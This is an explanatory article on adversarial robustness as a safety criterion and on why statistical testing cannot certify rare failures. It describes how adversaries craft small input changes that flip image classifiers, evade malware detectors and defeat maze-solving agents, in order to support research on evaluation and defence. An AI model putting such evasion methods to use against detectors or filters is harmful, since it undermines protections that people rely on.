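# Adversarial robustness as a safety criterion for machine learning, and the limits of human debugging

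## Trained models, adversarial examples and what robustness means

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine learning model performs on the worst input an adversary can choose within stated limits. Research on it began in computer security, where attackers kept rewriting spam and malware to get past filters and detectors. It became a large field after 2013, when researchers found that image-recognition networks with excellent test scores mislabeled photographs after changes too small for a person to see.

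Interest in adversarial robustness has since spread beyond security. Developers usually cannot tell from a network's internals where it will fail, so deliberately searching for inputs that break it may be one of the better ways to find out. How well the network withstands that search may also be a fair measure of its safety. Researchers disagree about how far either claim holds. Evaluating these claims requires exact definitions, starting with what counts as an error in a program that was trained rather than written line by line.

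### Fitted parameters and specifications

In a conventional program, a programmer writes the rules, but in a neural network the programmer writes only the outline of a calculation and leaves most of its numbers blank. An image classifier, for example, takes in an image as a long list of brightness values. Layer after layer, it multiplies its values by adjustable numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, to produce one score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is its answer. The adjustable numbers are called parameters, or weights, and a large network has hundreds of millions of them or more. The whole calculation is usually written $f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters.

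Training sets the values of the parameters $\theta$. A loss function gives each answer a penalty, which is small when the correct label has a high score and large when it does not. An algorithm adjusts $\theta$ a little at a time to lower the average penalty over a collection of labelled examples. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that quite different functions may do equally well by this measure. They add that, for most networks in practical use, mathematicians currently have no formula for which inputs will receive which label.

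A trained model is only useful if it also works on inputs outside its training set. Modern networks often work on such inputs, but they can fail when an input is unlike those they were trained on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs, which cannot label a fish correctly. That failure is easy to foresee, but others are not, because people cannot always guess which inputs will be unfamiliar to the model.

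Calling any of this an error requires a standard. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) borrows one from software engineering, defining a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, which states what the system should do. For an image classifier, the specification might be "give the label that a person would give". For other systems, it might rule out certain catastrophic actions or require predictions that obey the laws of physics. The training data contain only examples of the specification, so a model can match all of them and still violate the specification on other inputs.

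Standard practice is to train a model on one set of data and test it on another. Kohli and colleagues observe that this test measures average-case performance, meaning performance on inputs drawn at random from a given distribution. Good average-case performance constrains worst-case performance, which is performance on the most damaging permitted input, very little.

### The discovery in image classifiers

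In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network labelled correctly and searched numerically for very small pixel changes that would produce a different label. They called the altered images adversarial examples. The search succeeded reliably, and on some collections of photographs the altered images looked identical to the originals. Other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data, also tended to mislabel the same altered images, so the fault was not specific to one training run.

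Heavy random noise still left 51% of handwritten digits correctly classified, while tiny changes chosen to cause errors left none. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" of the space of possible inputs, which random sampling around an image would rarely find. In a later example from Kohli and colleagues, a classifier correctly labelled a photograph of a sloth with more than 99% confidence. After each pixel was changed by at most 0.0078 (about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image), it labelled the photograph a race car, again with more than 99% confidence.

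Security researchers had been studying the same problem, which they called evasion, in spam filters since at least 2004. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used a search to alter an image of a 3 until a simple classifier labelled it 7, though to a person it barely resembled a 7. Five to ten changes per file also got almost all malicious PDFs past a linear detector, and an attacker who could not see the detector's parameters did nearly as well. Small neural networks seemed much harder to evade, partly because the search stalled where the network's score was nearly flat. A modified search did considerably better.

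### Inputs that resemble nothing in the training data

Both papers started from a real input and altered it, and most later research did the same, but adversarial examples don't have to be made this way. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines an adversarial example broadly as any input that someone has deliberately chosen to make a model err. The input need not lie near any training example or look like one.

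Gilmer and colleagues described a range of limits that an attacker might face. At the strict end, the attacker is given an ordinary input and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. Under a looser limit, the attacker only has to preserve the content. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get the video past a copyright filter, but viewers will tolerate crude cropping as long as they can watch the fight. Other limits allow the attacker to submit anything that doesn't look suspicious, or anything that still does a certain job, such as malware that still runs. At the far end, there is no limit. They complained that work on defences had concentrated near the strict end without identifying a real attacker who would have to respect such a limit. They also noted that the problem is not unique to neural networks, since hand-written classifiers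 may have it too and camouflage works on people.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) built a contest around the loose end of this range. The task is deliberately simple. Given a picture, a model must answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers have full access to the model and may submit any picture. They win if the model answers "bicycle" for a picture that a panel of people unanimously judges to show a bird, or the reverse. To stop models from winning by always abstaining, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. To win the main prize, a defence must remain unbroken for 90 days.

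When an attacker changes a photograph of a bird imperceptibly, the right answer carries over from the original, so nobody has to look. Without an original, the panel has to judge what the specification requires for each input, which costs money and sometimes has no clear outcome. Brown and colleagues therefore confined the contest to unambiguous pictures.

Researchers still use the phrase "unrestricted adversarial example" imprecisely, according to *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for human evaluation of such images. *SCOOTER* defines one as a reference image altered in a way that people don't notice. This excludes images generated from scratch, which Brown and colleagues would include. Two papers that report robustness to "unrestricted" inputs may therefore be reporting on different things.

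### Threat models and access

No model can resist an adversary with unlimited powers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) mention an attacker who flips bits in the stored weights, or who changes a picture so much that it shows something else. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which states the adversary's goal, knowledge and permitted changes. Carlini and colleagues insist on one even when there is no attacker and the aim is to learn how badly a model can fail. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

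An attack is "untargeted" if it seeks any wrong label and "targeted" if it seeks a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious file to be labeled harmless and gains nothing from a harmless file being labeled malicious. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out, so a model may look more robust when tested against them.

An adversary's knowledge depends mostly on its access to the model. With white-box access, the adversary can see the model's parameters and activations (the intermediate values the network computes). With black-box access, it can see only the model's outputs. Access can also fall in between, since some adversaries see the probability of each label and others just the final answer, and some can submit only a limited number of queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the adversary has full knowledge, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography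 that a system should stay secure even if its design becomes public. A model that withstands every white-box adversary also withstands every black-box one under the same limits on changes to the input, but the converse does not hold.

A distance limit usually defines which changes are permitted. For images, a common measure of distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, called the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Other norms add up the changes across all the pixels, or count how many pixels changed. Every such limit is based on the assumption that a change this small cannot alter the correct label.

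### Two ways to measure robustness

Given a threat model of this kind, Carlini and colleagues set out two standard measures. The first is the expected worst-case loss within a distance limit:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,d(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs, and $(x,y)$ is an input drawn from it together with its correct label. The model is $f$, and $x'$ is an altered version of $x$. The distance between the two is $d(x,x')$, and $\epsilon$ (epsilon) is the largest distance that the threat model permits. $L$ is the loss, the penalty for answering $f(x')$ when the correct label is $y$. The $\max$ selects the altered input with the highest penalty, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over ordinary inputs. Without the $\max$, and with $x$ unaltered, the expression is the average loss that ordinary training tries to lower.

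A simple loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With this loss, the formula gives the share of ordinary inputs for which some permitted change produces an error. One minus that share is the robust accuracy, which papers report most often.

The second measure is the average smallest change that causes an error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\min_{x'\,:\,f(x')\ne y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

This time $\min$ picks out the input nearest to $x$ among all the inputs that the model gets wrong. An input that the model already gets wrong contributes a distance of zero. The formula has no $\epsilon$, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues regard the result, the average distance from ordinary inputs to the decision boundary, as a property of the classifier alone. The decision boundary is the surface where the model's label changes. Some papers report the median distance instead of the average.

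Both quantities are easy to define but usually impractical to compute exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate them by searching for bad inputs. A search that misses the worst input underestimates the loss, and one that misses the nearest error overestimates the distance, so either mistake makes the model look more robust than it is. Kohli and colleagues report that many models seemed robust against weak searches but scored essentially 0% against stronger ones. Only a certificate, a proof that no permitted change makes the model violate the specification, removes this doubt, and certificates for large networks require a lot of computation when they are available at all.

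Carlini and colleagues concede that a distance limit matches real threats poorly. They defend it as a minimum test, because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions. Passing the test is much less informative than failing it. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, generated inputs without a distance limit and defeated classifiers that had resisted small changes.

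### A worked example

Why should a change too small to see have any effect on the answer? A linear classifier, the simplest kind, shows one way it can happen. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds everything up and adds a constant:

$$s(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n+b$$

The answer is "bird" if the score $s(x)$ is above zero and "bicycle" if it is below zero. Suppose the input is a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives $n=3{,}072$ values, each between 0 and 1. Each weight is either $0.01$ or $-0.01$. One picture of a bird scores 0.2, so the answer is correct.

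An adversary may now change each input by at most 0.01, between two and three brightness steps out of 255. The worst choice is to lower every input that has a positive weight and raise every input that has a negative one. Each change then moves the score down by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. That is next to nothing, but there are 3,072 of them and they all push the same way:

$$3{,}072\times0.01\times0.01\approx0.307$$

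The score falls from 0.2 to about −0.107 and the answer flips to "bicycle".

Now let a coin toss decide whether each input goes up or down by 0.01. The individual changes are exactly as large as before, but most of them cancel. The standard deviation of the total, its typical size, grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

$$\sqrt{3{,}072}\times0.01\times0.01\approx0.0055$$

To flip the answer, the random changes would have to move the score by 0.2, about 36 standard deviations. The chance of this is less than one in $10^{282}$, by Hoeffding's inequality. Testing random changes of this size would almost certainly find no errors, even if the tests ran for the lifetime of the universe.

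For the same picture, the smallest change per input that flips the answer is 0.2 divided by 30.72 (the sum of the weights' sizes), or about 0.0065. This is the picture's contribution to the second measure, the average distance. Under the first measure, with the simple right-or-wrong loss, the picture counts as a failure when $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and as a success when $\epsilon$ is 0.005, so robust accuracy can be interpreted only if the limit $\epsilon$ is known.

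Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and also tested it on real data. Their linear classifier told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. When they changed every pixel's value by 0.25 in the direction worst for the classifier, the error rate rose to 99%. The change was visible, but the digits were still readable.

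Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they too behave almost linearly around any given input. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found networks markedly less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues take the intermediate view that networks are roughly linear near most inputs but curve sharply in a few directions, which tend to be the vulnerable ones. The calculation is exact for a linear classifier, where it proves that a large number of input dimensions alone is enough to produce adversarial examples, but for deep networks it is at best part of the explanation.

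### Accuracy, natural change and the frequency of failure

People use "robust" for several properties, and a model can have one without the others. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on ordinary test inputs. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) distinguishes accuracy from robustness to natural change, which is how well performance holds up under changes that involve no adversary, such as snow on a traffic sign, a different make of hospital scanner, or a new population of patients. Adversarial robustness is how well performance holds up against changes that someone has chosen to degrade it.

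*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the three by comparing two image classifiers built on the same network design, ResNet50. One had the standard training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The other was a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images from the web and their accompanying text.

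| Measure | Standard ResNet50 | CLIP ResNet50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.1% | 59.9% |
| Accuracy on ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same objects) | 35.1% | 60.5% |
| Median smallest change per pixel value that causes an error, white-box search | 0.0020 | 0.0002 |

The standard model is more accurate than CLIP on ordinary photographs. On renditions, it loses more than half its accuracy while CLIP loses none, so CLIP is far more robust to this natural change (second row). But an adversary with white-box access can make CLIP err with a change only a tenth as large as the standard model requires, so the standard model is more robust to adversarial changes (third row).

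Wang and colleagues found evidence that overlap between CLIP's training data and the test sets accounts for part of its success under natural change. The median includes any images that a model gets wrong without interference, so CLIP's lower accuracy may account for some of the tenfold gap. The ranking also depends on the threat model. When the adversary had to prepare the changes on a substitute model, fooling CLIP took slightly larger changes than fooling the standard model. The tenfold difference also doesn't show up in every measure. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, the same white-box search reduced both models' accuracy to practically zero.

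Newer models have not solved these problems. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta against nine kinds of everyday editing, such as compression and changes of brightness, and found that the models were generally not robust to them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) compares two open models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama was less accurate on clean images but lost less accuracy under attack, which does not necessarily mean that it gave more correct answers under attack. A review of defences, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), found that evaluations tend to cover a limited range of attacks, and recommends testing models against shifts in the data, noise and adversarial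 changes.

The last distinction is between adversarial robustness and a low failure probability, the chance that an input drawn from normal use causes a failure. The linear classifier above had a failure probability of practically zero under random changes but failed at once under deliberately chosen ones. Something similar happens with trained agents in more natural surroundings. Kohli and colleagues describe agents that found their way through simulated mazes as well as people did on average. Mazes drawn at random almost never gave them serious trouble, but a deliberate search found mazes in which they nearly always failed to reach the goal, even after the researchers simplified those mazes by removing many of the walls. Such an agent is reliable for a user who only meets random mazes, but a poor choice for anyone whose mazes might come from an opponent or from a part of the world that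 the random draw missed.

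## Why ordinary testing cannot show that a dangerous failure is rare enough

Even a user who only encounters random mazes needs to know how often the agent fails. They can estimate this by running the agent on random mazes and counting the failures. This works well when failures are common, but showing that failures are extremely rare takes an enormous number of tests. Engineers who certified aircraft software had worked this out long before the first adversarial attacks on image classifiers.

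### The chance of seeing a failure

Suppose a system has failure probability $p$, and a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from normal use. The system passes any one test with probability $1-p$. The chances of independent events multiply, so it passes all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

$$P(\text{at least one failure})=1-(1-p)^n\approx 1-e^{-np}$$

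The approximation holds when $p$ is small and $n$ is large, and it depends only on the product $np$. A tester who runs $1/p$ tests will see one failure on average, but has a 37% chance of seeing none.

Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. In a million random tests, the expected number of failures, $np$, is 0.001, and the chance of seeing a failure is just under 0.1%. The tester will almost certainly see no failures and be unable to distinguish this system from one that never fails.

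Trained agents can present the same problem at much higher failure rates. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested simulated humanoids that had learned to stand without falling. The median agent fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester would need more than 300,000 random attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more attempts than the agent's entire training took.

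### What zero failures in n tests establishes

In practice the tester doesn't know $p$ and has to reason backwards from the results. If all $n$ tests passed, how large could $p$ be before such a clean record became surprising? Taking "surprising" to mean a chance of less than 5%, the borderline value of $p$ satisfies:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

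The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which is very close when $p$ is small. So if $n$ tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about $3/n$, a result known as the rule of three.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The paper applied the rule to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the series. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

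The 95% figure means that if $p$ were above $3/n$, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that $p$ has a 95% chance of being below $3/n$.

The table applies both formulas, and adds the number of failures to expect from a service with a billion uses a day.

| Failure probability | Chance that a million random tests show a failure | Failure-free tests needed for a 95% upper limit this low | Expected failures per day at a billion uses a day |
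| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10^{-4}$ | practically 100% | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 63% | 3 million | 1,000 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 1% | 300 million | 10 |
| $10^{-9}$ | 0.1% | 3 billion | 1 |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day, while test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands. By the rule of three, 3,000 queries without a failure give an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate, which would still allow a million failures a day at a billion queries a day. Forecasting from small test sets and deliberately searching for failures can reduce the number of tests needed, but both require assumptions or information beyond a count of passes.

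### Test-driving cars

Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company that decides one accident caused by its car would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles without one. The car is then worth deploying only if its probability of causing an accident is below $10^{-8}$ per mile. To be 95% confident of this, the company would have to drive about 300 million miles without an accident. Uesato and colleagues say that it would need at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident, but a car exactly at the limit would have a 37% chance of covering that distance without an accident.

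Real accident statistics lead to almost the same number. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, starts from the 32,719 people killed on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

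That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. If the fleet is instead exactly as deadly as human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that testers would have to observe about 96 deaths to measure its death rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Safer cars would need longer tests because deaths would be rarer. But reported injuries (77 per 100 million miles) and crashes (190) are frequent enough that a few million failure-free miles would be informative.

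At the time, Google's test cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles without a death. From that record, the rule of three gives an upper limit of roughly 230 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish the cars' safety, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale. They called for new test methods and for regulations that could change as evidence came in, but expected some uncertainty to remain.

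### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software more than twenty years earlier. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have at most a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

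Testers could try to save time by fixing each bug as it appears, plotting how the failure probability falls and extending the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the flight requirement is about $2.8\times10^{-15}$ per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet it, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

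Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why progress in making software more reliable slows so much. Programmers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

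A Bayesian might object that nobody begins in complete ignorance. In Bayesian statistics, an observer has a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should put all their available information into the prior, and warns that using the 95% limit for the sake of caution can backfire in later decisions. The objection is fair, but the tests are then no longer the main source of confidence. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much a prior would have to contribute. For an observer who starts with no knowledge and sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another $t$ hours is:

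$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours})=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After a test with no failures, a system has only an even chance of running that long again without one. If engineers need an even chance of a billion hours without failure and can test for only a thousand, nearly all of their confidence has to come from sources other than testing.

One possible source of evidence is the track record of the development method. If every one of $n$ earlier products met its requirement, and the observer started with no opinion of the method, the estimated chance that the next product will meet its own is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, this leaves a one in twelve chance that the new product falls short. Mathematical proofs are another source, but they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

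Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a much weaker requirement or give up on measuring reliability by experiment. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even engineers who built a reliable enough system would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time. They attributed this to a shortage of evidence, which better statistics could not make up for. Engineers could instead design the surrounding system so that less depended on the software. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 failure-free tests could support a claim at that level.

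In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found that their basic message was still valid. They also corrected readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, explaining that the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. Confident claims are still common. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) told a workshop that expensive analyses meant to show that accidents are improbable enough "are so often wrong".

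### When the assumptions fail

Even 300 million tests without a failure support the $3/n$ limit only if the tests resemble real use, their results are independent, and the tester would recognise a failure.

Suppose a driving system fails once in every 1,000 miles of freezing fog and never in other weather. If one test mile in 100,000 has such fog, the failure probability during testing is $10^{-8}$ per mile. On a route where fog covers one mile in 100, the same system's failure probability is $10^{-5}$ per mile, a thousand times higher. Littlewood and Strigini note that a reliability figure applies only to a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert it for another. Jones and colleagues suggest that data from a trial with real users can partly solve this problem for language models, but not if usage changes later. If an adversary submits only inputs that cause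 failures, the rate measured in testing no longer applies at all. Updating the system causes a different problem, because the failure-free test record belongs to the old version and a bad fix can make the new one much worse.

When tests depend on each other, the sample is smaller than it looks. A tester might write 100 questions for a chatbot and reword each one 30 times, for a total of 3,000 prompts. If all the wordings of a question pass or fail together, there are only 100 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 3% instead of 0.1%.

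Dependence between failures also undermines a popular way to avoid long tests, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being difficult for everyone. Neural networks have a similar weakness, since the images that Szegedy and colleagues altered to fool one network often fooled others.

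Testing can't easily rule out such shared failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and shared failures occur once in ten million hours, about a thousand times as often as they would if the versions failed independently. Even at that rate, a hundred years of testing would most likely reveal no shared failures.

A failure that reviewers don't recognise is recorded as a pass. If they notice only a fraction $d$ of failures, a clean record of $n$ tests limits the product $pd$, not the failure rate $p$ itself, and the upper limit on $p$ rises to $3/(nd)$. With three million clean tests, the limit is one in a million if reviewers catch every failure, but one in 100,000 if they catch only a tenth. If they never recognise a certain kind of failure, no number of tests can limit its rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical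 reviewers, therefore recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before accepting a count of zero. Butler and Finelli point out that checking the results often takes longer than running the system. Faster computers have made huge numbers of simulated tests practical, but in their 2011 follow-up Littlewood and Strigini say that this makes it more important to ask whether the test software, including the part that judges each answer, can be trusted.

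### When ordinary testing is enough

Most of these difficulties disappear if no single failure costs much. The tester then only needs the average cost of errors, and a modest random sample estimates it well, however rare the failures are. Uesato and colleagues give a standard bound for costs between 0 and $a$. The average in the sample will understate the true average by more than $\epsilon$ with a chance of at most $\delta$, provided that:

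$$n\ge\frac{a^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

For a program that sorts holiday photos, each wrong label might have a loss of 1 and each right one a loss of 0, so $a=1$. About 15,000 photos are enough to estimate the error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and 600 are enough for five percentage points. These sample sizes do not depend on the failure probability $p$. The sample may miss a rare kind of error, but if that error is also minor, it adds almost nothing to the average loss.

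For the car company, one accident cancels the benefit of 100 million miles, so $a$ is about $10^8$. The bound grows with the square of $a$, so the required number of tests is $10^{16}$ times what it would be if $a$ were 1. This is pessimistic, because the bound doesn't take into account that testing may produce no accidents. If it produces none, the rule of three applies and the requirement grows only in proportion to $a$, but the company still needs 300 million miles without an accident.

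The amount of testing needed therefore depends on the kind of failure as well as on the system. A few thousand questions are enough to estimate how often a chatbot gets a historical date wrong. But safe answers to that many questions would be very little evidence about whether it will give someone working instructions for a dangerous chemical once in a hundred million conversations.

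## Reasons for and against treating adversarial robustness as a safety property

Computer scientists call a requirement a safety property if a single failure can violate it. One example is a rule that a chatbot must never give anyone harmful instructions. A single answer can break this rule, however many good answers the chatbot gives, whereas a target for average accuracy allows some errors. Claims about adversarial robustness can meet the technical definition, but researchers disagree about how relevant they are to safety in the everyday sense of preventing harm.

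### Requirements that one failure can refute

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) describes safety properties for programs made up of several processes running at once. The processes can take their steps in too many different orders to test them all, and a rare order may cause a failure that nobody can explain. Lamport therefore wanted to prove such programs correct, and sorted the claims to prove into two kinds. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen.

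In one of Lamport's examples, one process puts messages into a buffer that holds at most $b$ of them, and another process takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages never goes below zero or above $b$. The proof shows that the program starts in a permitted state and that no single step by either process leads from a permitted state to a forbidden one. Therefore no sequence of steps can reach a forbidden state, and there is no need to list the sequences.

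Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave a formal version. They treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, $\sigma$, and a property $P$ as the set of acceptable runs. $P$ is a safety property if the following holds for every run $\sigma$ that violates it:

$$\exists i\;\forall\beta:\;\sigma_i\beta\notin P$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ is any continuation. The formula means that the bad thing has happened by some identifiable point and nothing later can undo it. By contrast, no partial run can refute a liveness property, such as the claim that a program will finish, because a program that has not finished yet may still do so.

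Averages don't fit this definition. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a service that promises a mean response time under one second over all its runs. One very slow run does not by itself break the promise, because the other runs may be fast enough to make up for it. Similarly, one error does not show that a model's average-case performance is below a required level.

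A claim about robustness can be a safety property or an average. "No change of at most 0.01 per pixel value makes the model call this bird a bicycle" is a safety property, and one counterexample would refute it. Robust accuracy is an average, and a figure of 60% does not measure how harmful the failures on the other 40% of pictures would be.

Developers can't simply demand robustness everywhere, either. *Safety*, a chapter from a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning, gives the usual requirement for a model $f$ and a distance $d$:

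$$\forall x,x':\;d(x,x')<\epsilon\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)=f(x')$$

No useful classifier can meet the requirement that any two inputs closer together than $\epsilon$ get the same answer. The label has to change somewhere between the pictures it calls birds and the pictures it calls bicycles, and some inputs on either side of that boundary will be almost identical. Developers therefore have to limit the requirement to inputs with a clear correct answer, or replace it with a list of outputs that the model must never produce.

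### The argument from the worst case

The case for treating robustness as a matter of safety, and not only of security, rests on four premises:

- Some single failures do more harm than all of a system's successes do good.
- If a strong adversary cannot make a system fail, chance is unlikely to.
- Some systems come under pressure towards the inputs on which they fail.
- Greater capability does not by itself remove the weakness.

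Hardly anyone disputes that some failures are that bad. For the car company that Uesato and colleagues imagined, one accident outweighed 100 million good miles, and a more powerful system might do irreversible damage. But few systems can fail this badly, and even in those systems few errors are this serious. The premise also doesn't require perfect accuracy, since a car's vision system can regularly confuse oaks with beeches as long as it never mistakes a pedestrian for an empty road.

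Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for measuring adversarial robustness. Developers may expect real attackers. They may want to know the worst that could happen in an unpredictable environment. Or they may want to measure progress towards human-level abilities, because an adversary can often reduce a model that outperforms people on ordinary inputs to random guessing. Each reason requires a different test. A developer protecting one spam filter can assume that spammers don't know its parameters, but a researcher studying how badly a self-driving car could fail can't make that kind of assumption.

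Carlini and colleagues argue for testing the worst case because if a powerful adversary tries and fails to make a system misbehave, this is strong evidence that unforeseen randomness won't either. Let $E$ be the set of inputs the environment can produce, and $A$ the set the adversary can choose from. If $A$ contains $E$, and no input in $A$ causes a failure, then the failure probability is zero, no matter how often each input occurs. Testers then don't need to know how common freezing fog is on a particular route or drive 300 million miles.

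The adversary needs at least as much freedom as the environment, and the search has to be good enough to find a failure if there is one. Both conditions are hard to meet, and most published experiments do not meet the first.

The inference also works in only one direction, since an adversary's success does not imply that chance will often cause the same failure. The linear classifier described earlier failed immediately under chosen changes but almost never under random ones. Gilmer and colleagues cite a similar result for an artificial dataset, on which an adversary could reliably find errors even when the model got fewer than one random input in 100 million wrong. So a successful attack shows that a system is dangerous only if the failure would be so disastrous that even a tiny probability of it matters, or if something other than chance selects the inputs.

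### Small pixel changes and natural ones

Most experiments limit the adversary to small pixel changes, although Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a real attacker who would have to stay within such a limit. Papers about defences often imagine an attacker subtly altering a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

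A change that a person barely notices can also be large when measured in pixels. For most pictures, a sideways shift of one pixel is a big change under all the usual norms. Gilmer and colleagues tested how much this matters on the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks within its own limit of 0.3 per pixel value. When they altered only the background, with no limit on the size of the change, the model got every digit wrong. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six tries.

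An adversary's simplest attack is to submit ordinary, unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this attack easier because they raise the error rate on ordinary inputs.

Although no attacker chooses the changes that occur naturally, a classifier's resistance to artificial changes might still have been a good sign that it would resist natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 204 image classifiers in 213 test conditions. The natural tests used unedited photographs, including those in a newly collected version of the standard ImageNet test set and a collection of household objects in varied scenes.

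A more accurate model tends to do better on every test, which makes it easy to mistake accuracy for robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore measured what they call effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

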